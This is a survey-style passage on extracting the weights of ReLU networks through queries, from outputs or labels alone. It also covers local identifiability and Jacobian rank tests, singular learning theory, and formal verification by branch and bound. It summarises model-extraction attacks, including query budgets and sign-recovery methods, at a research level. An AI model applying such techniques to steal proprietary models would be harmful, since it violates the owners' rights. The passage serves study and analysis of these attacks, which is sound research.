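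In the same year, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the problem as code-breaking, with the architecture as the known cipher and the weights as the secret key. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can query any input, and receives the complete output in 64-bit arithmetic.

They compared the two methods on a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. Rolnick and Kording's method used about 4.2 million queries and had a worst-case output error of about 0.09. Their own method used 65,536 queries and had a worst-case error of about 4 × 10⁻¹². With 20 neurons in each hidden layer, Rolnick and Kording's method failed in all ten attempts, while theirs needed about 140,000 queries.

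The largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. It was trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They used about 3 million queries to recover every weight to within 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, and the recovered network's outputs matched the original's to within 4 × 10⁻⁸ for all inputs with entries between 0 and 1. Their deepest network had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and 1,110 parameters.

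The method was practical only for narrow layers, because it found the neurons' signs by trying combinations. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and far too many to try for 256. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search with methods that run in polynomial time. They tested these methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and recovered all but ten of the signs.

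This experiment carried out only part of the reconstruction, because it assumed that an earlier step had already recovered the weights of every layer up to sign. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction*, found that this earlier step was the real bottleneck. They ran it for more than 36 hours on the fourth layer of a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and it recovered six of that layer's neurons.

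### Eight hidden layers, with gaps

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explained why the earlier methods stopped at about the third layer. One cause is the loss of information that Berner and colleagues had expected to be a difficulty in deep networks. If only two first-layer neurons are active near some input, small changes to that input can move the later layers in at most two independent directions. A third-layer neuron with three active inputs then has three unknown weights, but the bend provides only two independent equations. In the fourth layer of one of the paper's networks, only about 6 per cent of the bends determined the visible weights uniquely. Combining pairs of bends from the same neuron made at least 90 per cent of them usable.

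The other cause is that bends from deeper layers can look as if they belong to the layer under study. This happens when the neurons in the layers between have the same on/off pattern at several bends, since those layers then act as one fixed matrix. Carlini and colleagues had considered such coincidences exceedingly unlikely, and they are rare in wide networks.

With both problems reduced, Liu and colleagues reconstructed two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only their outputs. The network trained on CIFAR-10 took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours, and the one trained on MNIST took about 300 million queries and under two hours. On a third network, with 16 neurons per layer, the method failed at the seventh layer. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors, which build up from layer to layer, as the main obstacle to going deeper.

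Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that can affect the output of the CIFAR-10 network. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the network has 3,072 inputs, which puts about 98 per cent of its weights in the first layer, the easiest to recover. A more informative measure is what they call coverage, the proportion of inputs for which the output doesn't depend on any missing weight, which was only 73 per cent. Most of the shortfall in coverage came from a single missing weight in the fourth layer that matters on 23 per cent of inputs. The relative output error was at most 0.00036 on roughly 73 per cent of inputs.

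These percentages refer to a box in which every input entry ranges from −1,000 to 1,000. Almost no inputs in that box resemble photographs, so coverage on real images could be higher or lower.

More queries would recover some of the missing weights but not others. Suppose that a network has one input, that its first layer computes u = σ(x) and v = σ(−x), and that its output is

σ(2u − v + 1).

This neuron switches only at x = −1, where u is zero, so its bend doesn't depend on the weight 2. But the weight affects the output for every x > 0, where the network computes 2x + 1. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable, a term that describes a limit of their method and not of identifiability. In this example, the slope is 1 just to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so the weight can be identified from the function by measuring those slopes as well.

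### Labels only, convolutions and lower precision

Many services return only a label such as "dog", without the network's numerical outputs. The labels reveal only the decision boundary, where the two largest outputs are equal. This boundary bends where it crosses a point at which a neuron switches on or off, and the bends also contain information about the weights. If a neuron never switches along a decision boundary, it produces no bend that the labels could reveal.

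Labels also determine less about a network than its outputs do. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number, or adding the same function to each of them, leaves every label unchanged. The best possible reconstruction from labels therefore consists of the weights of the hidden layers and an output layer that gives the right classes.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a polynomial-time method for reconstructing a network from its labels alone, but they used access to the network's internals when they tested the method's sign recovery on trained networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, by Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), describes the first complete reconstructions of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained to classify digits or pictures of clothing.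 The method recovered every neuron except those that are never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, recovered all 512 signs in a larger network, with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. But they again had help, since for each layer they assumed that the earlier layers and the unsigned weights were already known. They also cite a finding from *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) about neurons that are almost always on. Because these neurons rarely switch, their bends can become exponentially hard to observe. The polynomial running time of the 2025 method therefore doesn't extend to every network.

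| Work | Largest network | Access assumed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording | 2 hidden layers of 10 neurons, 210 parameters | Outputs | Output error up to 0.09 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons, 100,480 parameters | 64-bit outputs, architecture | Weights within 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Signs only: 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Outputs, architecture, all unsigned weights | All but 10 signs |
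| Liu and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 25,000 weights | 64-bit outputs, architecture | Relative output error up to 0.00036 on 74% of a large box |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | Labels, architecture | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |
| Tang and colleagues | Signs only: 8 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Labels, architecture, earlier layers, unsigned weights | All 512 signs |

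Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. One can write such a layer as an ordinary weight matrix. A 2 × 2 grid that slides over a 4 × 4 image has nine positions, so the matrix has nine rows of 16 entries. Each row contains the same four weights, in different positions, and zeros elsewhere. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this pattern in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* to recover the architecture as well as the parameters. The positions of the nonzero entries show the size of the grid and how far it moves at each step.

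Many of these networks also contain max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The function therefore also bends where two values tie for the maximum, even though no neuron switches on or off there. The change in slope at these bends is proportional to the difference between two rows of the matrix. Liu, Ma and colleagues exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from outputs and from labels.

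Most of the experiments so far used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas deployed networks often run at 32 or 16 bits. Abad and colleagues tested all three precisions and found that combining several outputs helped most at 32 bits. Some of their further refinements made the results worse at low precision, because the program could no longer reliably determine whether two nearby inputs were on the same side of a bend.

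### The same predictions from different weights

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often a copy predicts the same label as the original can be a misleading measure of the copy. The paper's program first recovered as many weight directions as it could, meaning each neuron's incoming weights up to scale and sign. It then filled in everything else by training on the original's labels. The first step did not test what labels reveal, since the program could read gradients, the outputs of hidden neurons and even the true weights.

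In a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, the program recovered 139 of the 256 directions, and about half the signs it assigned to them were correct, which is no better than chance. The copy still agreed with the original on every test input. In another network, which had 832 hidden neurons and was trained on CIFAR-10, the program recovered 807 directions, or 97 per cent, but the copy gave the same label as the original on only 58 per cent of test images.

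The copy of the first network agreed perfectly with the original because the data consisted of well-separated clusters, all of which the original classified correctly. Any other network that solves the task must then agree with it. Agreement rose from 14 to 100 per cent when the program fitted an output layer to the copy. The hidden layers only had to keep the clusters apart, which many different weights can do. When Biswas and colleagues drew inputs from a wider region, agreement fell to 43 per cent.

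They also compared ReLU networks with Leaky ReLU networks. The Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, here 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In eight runs on the architecture with four layers of 64 neurons, the program recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer with the Leaky ReLU, and none with the ReLU. A plausible reason is that the ReLU loses more information. When its input is negative, a ReLU neuron passes on nothing, while a leaky neuron passes on a hundredth of any change in the input. Biswas and colleagues prove that a leaky layer never reduces the number of independent directions it receives.

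The comparison is imperfect, however, because the leaky version of the program kept a candidate if it matched the true weights closely enough, while the ReLU version applied a stricter numerical test. On the smallest architecture tested, the order was reversed, and the program recovered an average of 4.9 of the eight deepest neurons for the ReLU and 3.3 for the Leaky ReLU. The activation function is therefore one of several influences on recovery.

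### What queries can provably learn

In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2023) presented an algorithm that chooses its own queries and proved that it always reconstructs certain networks. Both the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the size of the network. The algorithm covers networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions that rule out coincidences among the weights, and many networks with two hidden layers (the third layer in the title is the output). These include most networks whose first hidden layer has fewer neurons than both the input and the second hidden layer, such as those with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 200 neurons.

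No such theorem can hold for all deeper networks if standard assumptions in cryptography are true. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves this in its result on learning from queries. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which depend on a secret key. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish such a function from a random one by querying it. ReLU networks of a fixed depth can compute these functions, so an efficient program that learned to predict every network of that depth could distinguish them from random functions, which would contradict the cryptographic assumptions.

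This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which concern whether the answers determine the parameters, not how long it takes to find them. Similarly, a few encrypted messages may determine a cipher's key even when finding it is impractical.

The hardness result is also about the worst case among networks of a given depth. Trained networks may well be easier to reconstruct. Carlini and colleagues argue that they should be, because cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist chosen queries, and nobody designs networks for that purpose. The experiments support this argument for small networks, but neither theory nor experiment has settled the question for large, deep ones.

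### Carrying a certificate from the copy to the original

Suppose someone has reconstructed a network and wants a guarantee about the original. A computer can often use the copy's weights to produce a certificate, a proof that the copy satisfies some property on a stated set of inputs D. For a classifier, the property might be that the output for class y exceeds every other output by at least a margin m.

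Let f_k be the original's output for class k and f̂_k the copy's, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every class and every input in D. Then f_y is at least f̂_y − ε, and f_c is at most f̂_c + ε for any other class c. Therefore

f_y(x) − f_c(x) ≥ f̂_y(x) − f̂_c(x) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε.

If the copy's certified margin m is greater than 2ε, the original also chooses class y throughout D. For example, if m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the original's margin is at least 0.48. The factor of 2 is necessary because the copy's output can be too high for one class and too low for the other. The original's margin is only 0.48, for instance, where the copy outputs 0.50 and 0 but the original outputs 0.49 and 0.01.

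This argument doesn't require the two networks to have similar weights. It needs only ε, but ε must hold for every input in D. Biswas and colleagues derive such a bound from errors in the weights. A version of it that starts from the copy is as follows. Let e_l be a bound on the error in the weight matrix of layer l, q_l a bound on the error in its biases, and B_l a bound on the length of the copy's output vector at that layer. The difference u_l between the two networks after layer l then satisfies

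u_l ≤ (‖Ŵ^l‖ + e_l)·u_{l−1} + e_l·B_{l−1} + q_l, with u_0 = 0,

where ‖Ŵ^l‖ is the largest factor by which the copy's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The value after the last layer can serve as ε. The bound can grow quickly with depth. If eight further layers can each stretch vectors by a factor of 5, a difference of 0.000001 after the first layer may become 0.39 at the output.

The experimenters could measure the errors in the weights because they had the true weights. Someone who has only the answers to queries can't do this, and would have to establish ε from the answers themselves. That is impossible if the reconstruction may have missed a neuron. Take a network with 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that one of the original's outputs contains the term

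20σ(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19.5),

which is missing from the copy. The neuron is on only near the corner where every input equals 1, in a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ of the cube. A million random queries would almost certainly miss it, and the two networks would agree on all of them. At the corner itself they differ by 10, so a certified margin of 0.5 on the copy implies nothing about the original there.

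A similar neuron could be placed at any of the cube's 2²⁰ corners. No input in the cube turns on more than one of these possible neurons, so ruling them all out takes at least 1,048,576 queries. With 784 inputs, it would take about 10²³⁶. This particular neuron would be easy to find with queries outside the cube, since it is on for nearly half the inputs in a large box. But several neurons together can form a bump narrow enough to be missed by any finite set of queries, inside the cube or out.

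Knowing the architecture helps only partly. An observer who finds six of a layer's eight neurons knows that two are missing, but those two may never switch. In the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues, two of the eight hidden layers had only six neurons that switched anywhere in the box. Even if the observer finds every neuron, one of a neuron's weights may still be impossible to recover.

Bounding ε therefore requires information beyond the queries, such as a limit on how steep the original can be. With such a limit, agreement on a grid of points bounds the difference between the original and the copy. But for a network with 20 inputs, a grid with only three values per input has about 3.5 billion points. The owner could supply a much better bound by comparing the two sets of weights, but an owner who has the original's weights can certify the original directly and doesn't need the copy.

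## Measurements of identifiability in random and trained networks

Anyone who has a network's weights can check whether a given list of inputs determines them, at least among nearby parameters, by computing the rank of one matrix. Researchers have done this for thousands of small random networks and some trained ones.

### Outputs as sums over paths

The method uses a representation of ReLU networks that Stock and Gribonval introduced. A path begins at an input or at a neuron's bias and runs through one neuron in each later layer until it reaches an output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, times the bias if it begins at one. An output at x is the sum of the values of all paths to that output whose neurons are on at x, with the value of each path that begins at an input multiplied by that input's entry in x.

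The earlier network with two hidden layers is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) + σ(2σ(x₂) − σ(x₁) + 2).

At (3, 1) all four neurons are on. The two paths from x₁ have the values 1 and −1. The two from x₂ have the values −1 and 2, as do the two from the second-layer biases. The output is 3(1 − 1) + 1(−1 + 2) + (−1 + 2) = 2. At (3, −1) two of the neurons are off, so only one path from x₁ and one from a bias remain, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2.

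If no neuron is exactly on its boundary at a fixed input, a small enough change to the weights doesn't switch any neuron on or off. The same paths stay on, so the output is a linear function of the path values. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the path values, since the factors λ and 1/λ cancel along every path through it. Conversely, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues showed in their work on local identifiability that nearby parameters with the same path values differ only by rescaling, provided each neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight and either a nonzero bias or at least one nonzero incoming weight.

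There are far more paths than parameters, so the path values can't vary independently. For example, a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and 10 outputs has 25,720 parameters and about 212 million paths. The path values form a curved surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The outputs on a sample impose linear equations on the path values. The parameter vector θ is locally identifiable from the sample exactly when no other point of the surface near θ's path values solves these equations.

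### The rank test

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues based a test on this picture by replacing the curved surface with its tangent. The test uses the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output number on the sample and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that parameter. The rank R of the Jacobian is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the outputs on the sample. If the network has P parameters and H hidden neurons, R is at most P − H, because rescaling gives H independent parameter changes that leave the outputs the same.

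For the one-neuron network aσ(wx + b) + c, P − H is 4 − 1 = 3. Take a = w = b = 1 and c = −1, which gives the earlier function σ(x + 1) − 1. With the columns in the order a, w, b, c, the inputs −10, 1 and 2 give the rows

(0, 0, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1, 1).

These are independent, so R = 3. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give the rows

(2, 1, 1, 1), (3, 2, 1, 1), (4, 3, 1, 1).

The last row is twice the second minus the first, so R = 2. As before, the first three inputs determine the network, but inputs that all activate the neuron do not.

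The sufficient condition is that R = P − H. If it holds, θ is locally identifiable from the sample.

The necessary condition involves a second rank, R_A, which is the number of independent equations that the outputs impose on the path values. R is never larger than R_A. If the two are equal and below P − H, θ is not locally identifiable from the sample. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 are an example. The path values are aw, ab and c, and the three outputs x·aw + ab + c impose only two independent equations, so R = R_A = 2, which is below P − H. Both the necessary and the sufficient condition apply to almost all parameters.

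The two conditions don't determine whether θ is locally identifiable if R is below both R_A and P − H. In that case, some change in the parameters has no first-order effect on the outputs but may have a second-order one, just as t² has slope zero at t = 0 but is positive everywhere else. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, later proved that R is constant near almost every θ, and that the nearby parameters with the same outputs on the sample form a smooth surface of dimension P − R. If R is less than P − H, this surface has more than the H dimensions that rescaling accounts for, so θ isn't locally identifiable. For almost all parameters, the rank of the Jacobian is therefore enough to determine local identifiability.

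Full rank is still only a local result. The test can't detect distant alternatives, such as the sign reversal in the earlier three-neuron network.

### Functional dimension

A larger or more varied sample can raise the rank. The highest rank that any finite sample can give is the functional dimension of θ, which Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) defined and studied in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*. It varies between parameter settings of the same architecture. Their first example has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which also passes through a ReLU, so there are 7 parameters. For some settings, the function is flat on the left and then has two bends. Two bend positions, two slopes and a height determine it, so the functional dimension is 5. For other settings, one hidden neuron has no effect on the output, and the function has a single bend where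 it rises from zero. One position and one slope determine it, so the functional dimension is 2.

The architecture (2, 3, 3, 1) has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. Its parameters number

(2·3 + 3) + (3·3 + 3) + (3·1 + 1) = 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

With 25 parameters and 6 hidden neurons, the functional dimension is at most 25 − 6 = 19. By the earlier result of Grillo and Montúfar, some parameter settings attain this maximum. The dimension is lower, for example, when a neuron in the second hidden layer is always off, because its three incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight then have no effect. The remaining network has 20 parameters and 5 hidden neurons, so the functional dimension is at most 15.

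### Random networks

We can know that an open set of identifiable parameters exists without knowing how likely a random network is to be in it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often random networks have full rank. They drew 5,000 parameter settings for each architecture, with small Gaussian biases and Gaussian weights scaled as in ordinary practice. The networks had one output, without a bias, and the input layer was as wide as the hidden layers. They computed each network's Jacobian on Gaussian inputs, with 100 inputs for each unit of the highest possible rank. For three hidden layers of width 15, the highest possible rank is 690, so they used 69,000 inputs.

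| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% full rank | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Full rank thus goes from common to rare with two more hidden layers. The share of strictly identifiable networks may be even lower, since full rank doesn't rule out sign changes. But the sample may have underestimated the rank, although Grigsby and colleagues found the same pattern with other sample sizes.

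Always-off neurons probably explain part of this. A neuron after the first hidden layer is always off if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. With random signs, the probability of this is 1/64 at width 5 and 1/65,536 at width 15. Always-off neurons may also explain why the ranks below the maximum cluster at intervals of roughly the width in the wider and shallower networks, a question Grigsby and colleagues leave open. Grigsby and colleagues discount this explanation because losing a neuron should lower the rank by twice the width. That is right for a neuron between two hidden layers, but a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so losing it lowers the rank by the width plus one.

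Weights can also become free in less obvious ways. One is that two neurons in consecutive layers are never on together. Let the first layer compute u = σ(x) and v = σ(−x), and let a neuron in the next layer compute

σ(v − ku − 0.5).

For x > 0, v is zero and the neuron is off for every k ≥ 0. For x < 0, u is zero. The weight k therefore never affects the output, although both neurons switch on and off.

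Another is that a layer's outputs satisfy a linear equation wherever the next neuron is on. If u₁ = σ(x) and u₂ = σ(x − 1), then

σ(u₁ + u₂ − 5) = σ(2u₁ − 6)

for every x, because both sides are zero up to x = 3 and u₂ = u₁ − 1 beyond it. One can move from the first set of weights to the second continuously without changing the function.

When Grigsby and colleagues kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full rank fell slightly. Wider layers have fewer always-off neurons, which should raise this share, so something else must be lowering it. A plausible cause is that five inputs can move a layer of 15 neurons in at most five independent directions at a time, which makes linear equations between the neurons' outputs more common.

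### Networks trained on handwritten digits

We can infer little about trained networks from random ones, because training changes which neurons are on for which inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of equal width w and 10 outputs on 6,000 MNIST images. These networks have 2w² + 797w + 10 parameters and 3w hidden neurons, so the rank is at most 2w² + 794w + 10. After training, the researchers computed the rank separately on the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 inputs of pure Gaussian noise.

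On Gaussian noise, the rank was at or close to its maximum in nearly all the networks, whose widths ranged from 1 to 85. Most of these trained networks were therefore locally identifiable from noise inputs, or nearly so. This doesn't conflict with the result of the random experiment, because the trained networks had 10 outputs instead of one and their widest layers were much wider than those in the random experiment.

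On images, the rank stayed below the maximum. Up to a width of 25, the training and test images gave nearly the same rank, which suggests that more digits would not have raised it. Beyond that width, the rank was lower on the training images than on the test images, and both were further below the maximum. The digits therefore don't determine these networks, even locally, and 20,000 test images are not enough by the earlier measure of test adequacy. If the rank is full on noise but not on the test images, some nearby parameters give exactly the same outputs on every test image but different outputs elsewhere.

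This is a problem for the argument that a student that fits its teacher's data perfectly has recovered the teacher. Even if one of these trained networks were the teacher and its outputs had no noise, many different students would fit its outputs on the images perfectly.

Some of the rank is lost because of the data. If a pixel is black in every image, the weights leading from it never affect the output, so each such pixel lowers the rank by w whatever the network has learned. The sample size also limits the rank. The training images give 60,000 output numbers, and for widths of 65 or more the maximum rank is larger than that, so no network that wide could reach it on the training set.

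Neither cause explains why the rank falls during training, since the images stay the same. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues followed one network of width 30 for 3,000 passes through the training set. The rank on the training images fell throughout training, even long after the network stopped making errors on them. The rank on the test images fell more slowly. The rank on Gaussian noise fell from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769. If the noise sample was large enough for the rank to reach the full functional dimension, the final network had 861 independent directions of hidden symmetry.

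Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also made the task harder. Adding noise to the images raised the rank on the training images almost to the maximum. Replacing up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels with random ones also raised it, although at width 30 most of the rise came with the first 500 random labels. The rise was clearer at widths 50 and 60. The researchers conclude that rank and the complexity of the learned function are positively correlated.

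Despite the correlation, rank isn't a reliable guide to performance. Between widths 12 and 85, the test error fell from 10.1 to 5.8 per cent, while the rank on the images rose because larger networks have more parameters. A comparison across widths would therefore suggest that higher rank goes with lower error, but the experiment with random labels suggests the opposite.

### The cost of the test

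For the network of width 30, 20,000 inputs give a Jacobian with 200,000 rows and 25,720 columns, which is about 5 billion entries, or 21 gigabytes in single precision. Automatic differentiation fills in the matrix fairly quickly, but Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that computing its rank takes longer. With standard methods, doubling both the rows and the columns multiplies the work of computing the rank by about eight. A network with a million parameters, which is small today, would need a matrix of at least a trillion entries to test for full rank.

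The rank R_A is harder to compute because it requires a matrix with one column for each path up to the last hidden layer. At width 30, this matrix has about 21 million columns. In 2022, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues left open the problem of computing R_A efficiently.

A random sample can also miss rare behavior. In their work on trained networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that a random sample reaches the full functional dimension with high probability if it has at least 2n*/p inputs, where n* is the size of the smallest sample that can reach it and p is the probability of the rarest on/off pattern. For the network of width 30 at full rank, n* is at least 2,563, because each input gives 10 numbers. If the rarest pattern occurs once in a million inputs, the bound is more than 5 billion inputs.

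Barring rounding errors, a single sample that gives full rank is enough to show that the parameters are identifiable. If the rank is lower, that sample doesn't determine the parameters, but another might.

Rounding makes even the rank of a fixed matrix uncertain. In exact arithmetic, a direction that changes the outputs by a billionth counts toward the rank as much as any other. A computer has to treat values below some threshold as zero, so the measured rank depends on the threshold.

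### The case for degenerate parameters

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), gives a reason to welcome low rank, which has so far looked like a defect. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which one starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings, gives more weight to settings that fit the data well, and averages their predictions. Its central quantity depends on how many settings give a function close to the true one.

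The functions aσ(x + b) have an incoming weight fixed at 1, which rules out rescaling. Here a and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. If the true function has a = 0.5 and b = 0, the parameters are identifiable, and only about 0.05 per cent of settings give outputs within a root-mean-square tolerance of 0.01 from the truth. If the true function is zero, a must be 0 but b can be anything, and about 1.7 per cent of settings come that close. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10 reduces the first percentage by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

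In general, the share of settings within distance t of the truth shrinks like t^{2λ}, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is 1 in the identifiable case above and 1/2 in the degenerate one. Watanabe proved that, under certain assumptions, Bayesian prediction from n examples has an expected excess error of about λ/n, measured as average loss in log-probability. With 1,000 examples, this is about 0.001 in the identifiable case and 0.0005 in the degenerate one, so the degenerate case needs about half as much data for the same accuracy.

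An ordinary identifiable model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Singular models can have a much smaller λ, so they can learn as if they had far fewer parameters. *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) argues that this applies to neural networks. A vast number of weight settings can make a large network compute the same simple function, because many of the weights then have no effect. Bayesian learning automatically favors simple functions because they take up more of the parameter space. On this view, requiring identifiable parameters rules out exactly the settings that allow a large network to generalize. The measured rank falls during training and rises with random labels, as one would expect if gradient descent were also biased toward simple functions.

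Existing theorems support only part of this argument. Watanabe's general results assume that the likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters. They don't apply directly to ReLU networks, whose outputs are only piecewise polynomial in the parameters. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) proves a result for deep ReLU networks, assuming that a smaller network generated the data. It bounds a quantity that governs the Bayesian prediction error, and the bound doesn't grow when the fitted network has more layers than necessary. The theorem depends on the assumption about the smaller network, and it applies to Bayesian averaging rather than to a single network found by gradient descent.

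Rank and λ are also different quantities. In the example, the rank is twice λ both where a ≠ 0 (rank 2) and where a = 0 (rank 1). This relation holds when the rank is constant nearby and the best parameters form a smooth surface. It fails for aσ(wx) at a = w = 0, where every derivative is zero, so the rank is 0, but λ is 1/2 if the true function is zero.

For networks trained in the usual way, the link between functional dimension and generalization is a conjecture supported by some measurements. Grigsby and colleagues suggested in 2023 that parameters with low functional dimension compute simpler functions, which are more likely to do well on new data. They also suggested that gradient descent may favor such parameters because the loss is flat in more directions around them. In 2024, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote that functional dimension had still not been formally connected to the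 generalization gap, which is the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data.

The theorem closest to a guarantee in Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' paper concerns the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. This dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can put the outputs above or below chosen thresholds, by some margin, in every combination. They proved that, for networks with one output and a small enough margin, the functions near θ have a fat-shattering dimension at least as large as the functional dimension of θ. High functional dimension therefore implies high flexibility, but a guarantee would need the converse, that low functional dimension implies low flexibility.

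Even with such a theorem, the measured ranks might be too high to give a useful bound. A classical bound on the generalization gap is of order √(LP/n), up to logarithmic factors, for a network with L layers and P parameters trained on n examples. With four layers, 25,720 parameters and 6,000 examples, this is about 4.1, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Replacing P with the functional dimension of 24,769 also gives about 4.1. The rank would have to be about 15 for the bound to reach 0.1.

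A supporter of singular learning theory could reply that exact rank is too strict a measure. With 6,000 examples, a parameter change that barely alters the outputs is practically unconstrained, yet the rank counts it the same as a change that alters every prediction. A useful bound would probably have to account for how strongly each parameter direction affects the outputs, whereas identifiability only requires a nonzero effect.

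## Proving properties of a network whose weights are known

A worst-case guarantee concerns a single function, unlike functional dimension, which describes how a network responds to changes in its parameters. Anyone who has the weights can try to prove such a guarantee directly with a program called a verifier. The user supplies the network, the input set D_in and the set D_out of acceptable outputs.

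In practice, the user usually describes a violation rather than the property itself. For a classifier that should choose class y throughout D_in, a violation is an input in D_in where f_c(x) ≥ f_y(x) for some other class c. The difference f_y − f_c is also the output of a ReLU network, because one can subtract row c of the last weight matrix from row y. The verifier therefore only has to prove, for each c, that this difference stays positive on D_in. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time.

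### From intervals to splits

The earlier ramp function is small enough to verify by hand. Take the network

r(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1)

with inputs from −1 to 2, and suppose that we want to prove r(x) ≤ 1.2. The claim is true, since the ramp never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron's input lies between −2 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The upper bound of 2 combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 with the second neuron's output at x ≤ 1, and no single input gives both.

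Linear relaxations avoid some of this error by keeping track of x. Suppose a neuron's input t ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output then lies on or below the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph,

σ(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

and on or above the line αt for any α between 0 and 1. For the ramp, this gives σ(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) and σ(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1). With α = ⅔, we get

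r(x) ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − ⅔(x − 1) = 4/3.

The slope α matters because α = 0 would give the bound 2 again. In a deep network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs.

Since 4/3 is still above 1.2, the verifier now splits on the first neuron, treating its on and off cases separately. If the first neuron is off, then x ≤ 0, so the second neuron is off too and r(x) = 0. If the first neuron is on, its output is x, and the bound σ(x − 1) ≥ x − 1 gives r(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Both cases satisfy the claim, so the proof is complete without a split on the second neuron.

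This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes it as a search through a binary tree. The root is the original problem, and each split produces two smaller problems. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is affine, and the verifier can solve the remaining problem by linear programming. Since the number of on/off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, verifiers try to prove or refute whole branches early. They skip splits on neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the current branch and choose the order of the remaining splits carefully. Verifiers for networks with few inputs often divide the input region instead.

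### Hard in the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early verifier for ReLU networks and stated that the verification problem is NP-complete. The problem is to determine whether D_in contains an input whose output violates the property, where linear inequalities describe both D_in and the violation. Because the problem is in NP, whenever a violation exists, there is short evidence of it that a computer can check quickly. Because the problem is NP-hard, a fast algorithm for it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

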